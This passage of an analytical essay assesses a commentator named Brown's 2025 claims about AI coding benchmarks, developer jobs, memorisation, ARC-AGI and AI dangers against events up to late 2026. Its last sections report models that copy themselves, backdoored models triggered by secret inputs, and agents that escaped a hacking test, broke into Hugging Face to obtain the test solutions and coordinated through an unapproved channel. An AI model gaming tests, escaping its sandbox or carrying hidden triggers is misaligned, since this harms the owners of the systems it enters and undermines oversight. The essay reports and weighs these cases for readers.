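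Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which asks for a faster version of part of a Python library. The prompt lists which features to include and which to leave out, describes the hidden checks and gives the required speed. Cognition says models have become very good at such tasks but still "struggle to infer user intent", to respect unstated constraints and to foresee the long-term consequences of a change. This list resembles Brown's own criticisms. The first benchmark checks whether a model that is told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug in a similar place nearby, and whether it reuses what the project already has. Brown described both weaknesses in February 2025 when he discussed duplicate code.

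At the launch in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Other models' scores fell much further. Grok 4.7's, for example, fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

These figures don't measure the share of changes that a maintainer would accept, since a change can earn partial credit. They also don't show that AI is worse than people. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks kept finding flaws in the human work. Maintainers also reject human-written changes. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the independent AI evaluator METR, four maintainers judged 296 AI-written pull requests and 47 human-written ones that had already been merged, and approved only 68%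 of the human-written ones.

The evidence therefore favours Brown's premise as a comparison between two kinds of work, since models do markedly better when someone has spelled out what is wanted. It doesn't show a fixed limit on what models can do, because a model that scores nearly half marks on a test of unstated requirements has some of the judgement that he found missing in early 2025.

### Developer jobs

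On 17 February 2025 Brown responded to a widely shared graph that showed a collapse in software job postings. He pointed out that its data came from a single job board and began only in 2020. For a longer view he looked at employment in the US information sector, where a bump in 2022 and a trough in 2024 reminded him of 2000 to 2002. The fall from 2000 to 2011 was far larger than the recent one. He argued that companies had hired too many developers when the pandemic moved business online and were now correcting this. He was sure that AI had some effect but thought the end of the boom probably explained more of the fall.

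That was a reasonable view at the time, though the information sector is a rough proxy. It includes publishers and film studios and leaves out programmers who work for banks. Brown admitted the match was imperfect.

The figures for November 2026 are harder to explain in this way. Neil Irwin and Courtenay Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the study names AI as a possible cause. RAISE US has a stake in the question. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reported that it is a non-profit that helps workers adapt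 to AI and that its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

A correction after too much hiring should bring employment back to its old trend, so it does not by itself explain why employment fell 1.5 million below that trend. Something else must have contributed, whether AI, higher interest rates or a change in what companies need. Coding agents cannot have started the decline, because it began in April 2023, almost a year before Cognition launched Devin. The study also covers white-collar work in general, and software developers are only a small part of that. Brown's explanation may still be right for the fall he was looking at in early 2025, but it is a poor guide to hiring at the end of 2026.

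## What Brown says about benchmarks, general intelligence and AI dangers

In April 2025 Brown wrote that AI is good at repeating what it has memorised, but bad at judgement and at anything it has seen few examples of. If he is right, a model may score highly on a benchmark only because the answers were in its training data, and it may do far worse on a new problem.

Training adjusts an LLM's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training texts well. The model doesn't look answers up in a library of those texts, but it can reproduce a passage almost word for word if the passage occurs often enough in them. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model recalled it or worked it out. The best check is to set problems whose answers nobody has published.

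In March 2025 Brown wrote that LLMs do well when nearly every answer on the internet is correct, as with tutorials for LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles. Where much of the published code contains mistakes, he thought the result was a coin flip. He cited *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), a study of how models complete code in bug-prone places. About 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the mistake a programmer had made there and later fixed. This is good evidence that models copy code, including its mistakes. It doesn't support the coin-flip claim, because 44% is the share of the models' bugs that were copies, not the share of their answers that were wrong.

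### Puzzle rankings, Manus and SWE-Lancer

Brown most bluntly accused AI models of relying on recall in his reply to Sam Altman's boast about o3's rank among competitive programmers. He joked that by the end of the year the model might be able to fetch answers from "its Terabytes of online storage" faster than a person could write the program. He added that nobody had connected the ranking to business value.

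Altman's own figures make it hard to believe that the models rely on recall alone. OpenAI's first reasoning model ranked at about one millionth, a later one ranked in the top 10,000, and o3 then reached 175th, though old puzzles and their solutions had been online all along. Contest organisers also write new puzzles for each event. OpenAI may have trained each model on more puzzles than the last, but if practice on old puzzles helps with new ones, the model has learned something. Brown's point about business value doesn't depend on how the models find their answers.

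Brown had a better case a week later, against news reports that Google's AI Co-Scientist had solved in two days a problem about drug-resistant bacteria set by a team at Imperial College. He linked to an article in Pivot to AI, a publication critical of the industry, which said that Google's system already had an earlier paper by the team that contained the answer. If so, the system had found an existing answer, which is useful but isn't the discovery the headlines described.

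Brown criticized the claims made for Manus, which a start-up launched in March 2025 as "The General AI Agent." The company claimed that Manus had solved problems on the freelance sites Upwork and Fiverr. Brown noted that the company, unlike Cognition, had not claimed that anyone paid for the work and had not posted a recording that people could examine closely. He did find one video in which Manus wrote a script to turn a data file into an Excel spreadsheet, a $10 job. But Manus had not bid for the job, no client had chosen it, and nobody in the video checked the output.

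Within days, headlines announced that China was on the brink of human-level AI. Brown instead recommended a hands-on test by MIT Technology Review. In that test, Manus beat OpenAI's research tool on two of three tasks, but it took much longer and was prone to crashes. The reviewer thought it best suited to tasks a skilled intern could do in a day. Brown described Manus as slightly better and much slower than a competing product, which is a little ungenerous but far closer to the test results than the headlines were.

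Brown found more to like in SWE-Lancer, the OpenAI benchmark behind the false headlines about $400,000. Clients had paid $1 million in total for its tasks, and he accepted the fees as a measure of difficulty. He also liked that professional programmers had written tests for the tasks, so OpenAI could include jobs that came without any. But all the tasks came from one company, Expensify, and seemed to use the same web technology. His main objection was that the models got the freelancers' clarifications in advance, which takes away much of what he regards as engineering.

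He also saw no sign in the paper of tests that checked whether a change had broken another feature. Without such tests, a fix that repaired the search box but disabled the login page could still earn its full fee. Finally, he predicted that LLMs would soon memorise Expensify's public issues and fixes, so the benchmark would not be useful for long.

This later happened to a better-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of the one Cognition had used for Devin. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to a guide by the research group Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing problems in training raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can say how far off a given score is. OpenAI's finding confirms Brown's general warning about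 published benchmarks, but not his forecast for SWE-Lancer.

Some people who built products on LLMs shared his doubts. *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* (2025) describes a start-up whose software looks for flaws in code. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the company tried nearly every major new model and saw only small improvements, while scores on SWE-bench kept rising. The essay acknowledges that the product's design could have been the cause, but other founders had told its author much the same.

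### A benchmark that Brown trusted

On the day ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, Brown praised the benchmark in *On Benchmarks and Vibes* (2025) for distinguishing "understanding" from "regurgitating". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Brown argued that few web pages print such puzzles next to their answers, so the benchmark was a better measure of whether models reason or are "just fancy autocompletes".

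The first results supported his view. LLMs without added reasoning scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in single digits, according to the launch statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted on his blog. At least two people had solved each puzzle, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the benchmark and its annual contest, explains that between two and ten people tried each puzzle, so some of them may have failed many.

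As of December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6%. On 17 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 had passed 92% in the preceding days.

A defender of Brown can say that he was correctly describing the models of early 2025. The defender can add that companies knew the test's format and could train their models on thousands of similar puzzles, so a high score might show little beyond skill at grid puzzles. Not every recent model does well, either, and one that NVIDIA released in October 2026 scored 1.9%.

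A critic can reply that Brown approved of this test before anyone knew the results. ARC Prize reports top scores only on puzzles it keeps private, to guard against memorised answers. If practice on some puzzles lets a model solve others it has never seen, people would usually call that learning to reason about them.

The critic can also point to a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into an unfamiliar game and leaves it to discover the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model wrote down how each game worked as logical rules, and that it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Its score depended heavily on memory. It got 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its earlier reasoning. Brown's comparison with the man in *Memento* therefore correctly pointed to a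 way a model could still fail, but the failure disappeared once the testers gave it a better memory.

Mathematics offers the clearest cases, because a model can't recall a proof that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra*, its launch announcement, that the model had helped to solve long-standing open problems. On 6 October 2026 the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, together with a version that a computer can check. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding approximate solutions even slightly better than those the standard methods give is as hard as exactly solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), quoted Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. The AI no doubt used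 techniques from its training data, as mathematicians use what they have read, but the proof itself wasn't in that data.

The critic has the stronger argument, because Brown's statement that AI is bad at things it has rarely seen no longer describes the best models. An idea he quoted from an expert in April 2025 has held up better. The expert said that "inference-time search", in which a model produces many answers and picks the best, works only where someone can write code that defines a good answer. That is possible for grid puzzles and formal proofs, but not for a client's unstated wishes. Whether a computer can check the answer seems to predict where AI has improved fastest better than whether the answer was already online. It also fits the lower scores on FrontierCode.

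### The estimate of 70 years

In March 2025 Brown also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He reported on a study that, as he read it, put AGI about 70 years away with current techniques. He admitted that it confirmed his existing biases, but he thought it had a mathematical rigour that predictions of near-term AGI lacked.

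Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, measured intelligence by counting failures before the right answer. To test writing, they gave a model the beginning of a text and had it rank all possible next words. If the human author's next word came fourth, that counted as three failures.

Long runs of failure were rarer than short ones, and over much of the range the counts closely followed a power law:

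P(X = x) ∝ x^(−α)

X is the number of failures, and a larger α means that long runs of failures are rarer. If α is above 3, the average and variance of X are both finite, and the researchers call the model "Autonomous" because it can reliably succeed within a few tries. If α is between 2 and 3, only the average is finite. If α is below 2, neither is finite, and the researchers compare the model to someone trying answers blindly. In most of the language tests, α was below 2.

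They then measured α for Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models did better, roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes. By extending that line, they estimated that a model would need 10^26 parameters to reach α = 3 on general web text.

The number of years comes from Moore's law, which they took to mean that chips double in performance every 18 months. They started from a largest trainable model of 10^12 parameters. A model with 10^26 parameters is 10^14 times bigger, which takes about 46.5 doublings, or 70 years. Mathematics, law and coding needed only 10^18 parameters, which takes 20 doublings, or 30 years.

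The largest Qwen model is 144 times the size of the smallest, and the forecast extends the line by another factor of more than 10^15. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models were already falling below the line on several tasks, which would make the wait even longer. But they also found that newer models tended to beat older ones. In their forecast, only model size increases, so better training can keep a large model on the line but can't raise the line.

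The choice of task is an even bigger weakness. After "she poured herself a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" make sense, but the test accepts only the word the original writer used. Even a very intelligent person would get some answers wrong. The test measures how well a model guesses other people's wording, which is not the same as matching people at most intellectual tasks, yet Brown called the result AGI.

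Brown also repeated the study's claim that the required model would have 100,000 times as many parameters as all of humanity has neurons. Parameters are more like the connections between neurons, and a brain has at least a thousand times as many connections as neurons, so comparing parameters with connections lowers the ratio to 100 or less.

AI was proving famous conjectures less than two years after the study estimated that it would need 30 years for mathematics. Brown used α to predict what AI will be able to do, and these proofs show that α is a poor guide. They don't strictly refute the calculation, since a model can find a proof while its α stays below 3.

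His other evidence on AGI was mixed. He cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is relevant expert opinion, but it doesn't cover new approaches. He also compared a *New York Times* article on AGI by Kevin Roose with Roose's enthusiastic 2022 article on cryptocurrency and showed how alike they sounded. The resemblance is a reason to be careful with Roose's enthusiasm, but it has no bearing on what the models can do.

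### The dangers that Brown ranks first

In February 2025 Brown wrote that he worried about many things in AI safety, but that AI "escaping into the Internet" was not in his top 100. He was responding to a paper which reported that two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, had started separate copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials when researchers told them to try. Brown pointed out that programmers call self-copying software a worm, and that worms go back to the Morris worm of 1988.

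The comparison is a fair reply to headlines that treated self-copying as unheard of, but it leaves out an important difference. A worm repeats fixed steps and stops where they don't work, while an agent can look for another way. A worm can run almost anywhere, though, and a large model needs expensive hardware whose owner might well notice it.

Two weeks later Brown wrote that he was "FAR more terrified" of what a malicious person or an incompetent OpenAI employee could make an LLM do than of its becoming self-aware or escaping. He was writing about backdoors, hidden changes that make a program misbehave when given a secret trigger. A programmer had built one into an open coding model, and Brown saw almost no chance of anyone telling the altered model from the original. He recalled a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, who had hidden a backdoor in a compiler, the program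 that turns source code into something a computer can run. The source code looked clean. A skilled programmer could still find the backdoor by reading the compiler's output, but Brown knew of no equivalent skill for LLMs.

Research from the same month supported the concern. In a paper that the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) quoted on his blog, researchers trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The models also behaved badly in other ways, but only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would see nothing wrong. In March Brown cited a partial answer, an experiment in which four teams examined a model with a hidden objective and three uncovered it. That made him feel better, "just a little bit, though".

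He has been much more dismissive of the idea that AI will cause human extinction. In October 2025 he published "No, AI Will Not Doom Us All", a reply to the school of thought behind the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its description on Internet of Bugs lists harms that AI was already causing, such as chatbots posing as therapists, crashes of self-driving cars, and a man jailed after police facial recognition picked the wrong person. In *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, from late 2025, he called the extinction theory "unsupported nonsense" and argued that technology executives would rather the public worry about extinction than about disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. He also rejected the idea that nobody can stop or regulate AI.

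An executive's motive for repeating a warning doesn't make the warning false. According to Brown's own list of sources, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, signed both the statement on extinction and a separate call for "red lines" on AI that Brown faults a science channel for leaving out. A person can evidently take both kinds of danger seriously. Brown makes a good case for dealing with present harms, and it doesn't depend on the claim that the other dangers are imaginary.

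### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison wrote at the time that the agents were after the solutions to the test. METR reported in August that hundreds of agents took part after communicating through an unapproved channel, and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

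Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs (about one in 23,500), in which its models had got into real systems. The prompts had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September, when it judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

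These were unauthorised break-ins. Self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto another computer and keeps running there, was not central to either company's incidents, so they don't show that Brown was wrong to rank it so low.

Careless staff, a danger Brown did rank high, played a large part in both cases. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argued in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. She thinks talk of autonomous machines suits OpenAI because it shifts the blame. This is close to the view of Brown, whose earlier videos on Internet of Bugs include one titled "ChatGPT is too basic to 'scheme' or 'cheat'".

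But carelessness explains only how the agents could get out. No attacker directed them, and nobody had asked them to break into another company. Brown's February 2025 list contrasts malicious and incompetent people with science fiction, and it leaves out agents that do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary task. A company that planned only for the people on his list would have missed this risk. Brown is not known to have commented on these incidents.

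His fear of malicious users has held up best. Krebs on Security (2026) warned in March that agents with access to a person's files and accounts were blurring the line between "trusted co-worker and insider threat". According to the news site CyberScoop, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November that attacks by people using AI had risen markedly since September, many of them with cheap open models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.
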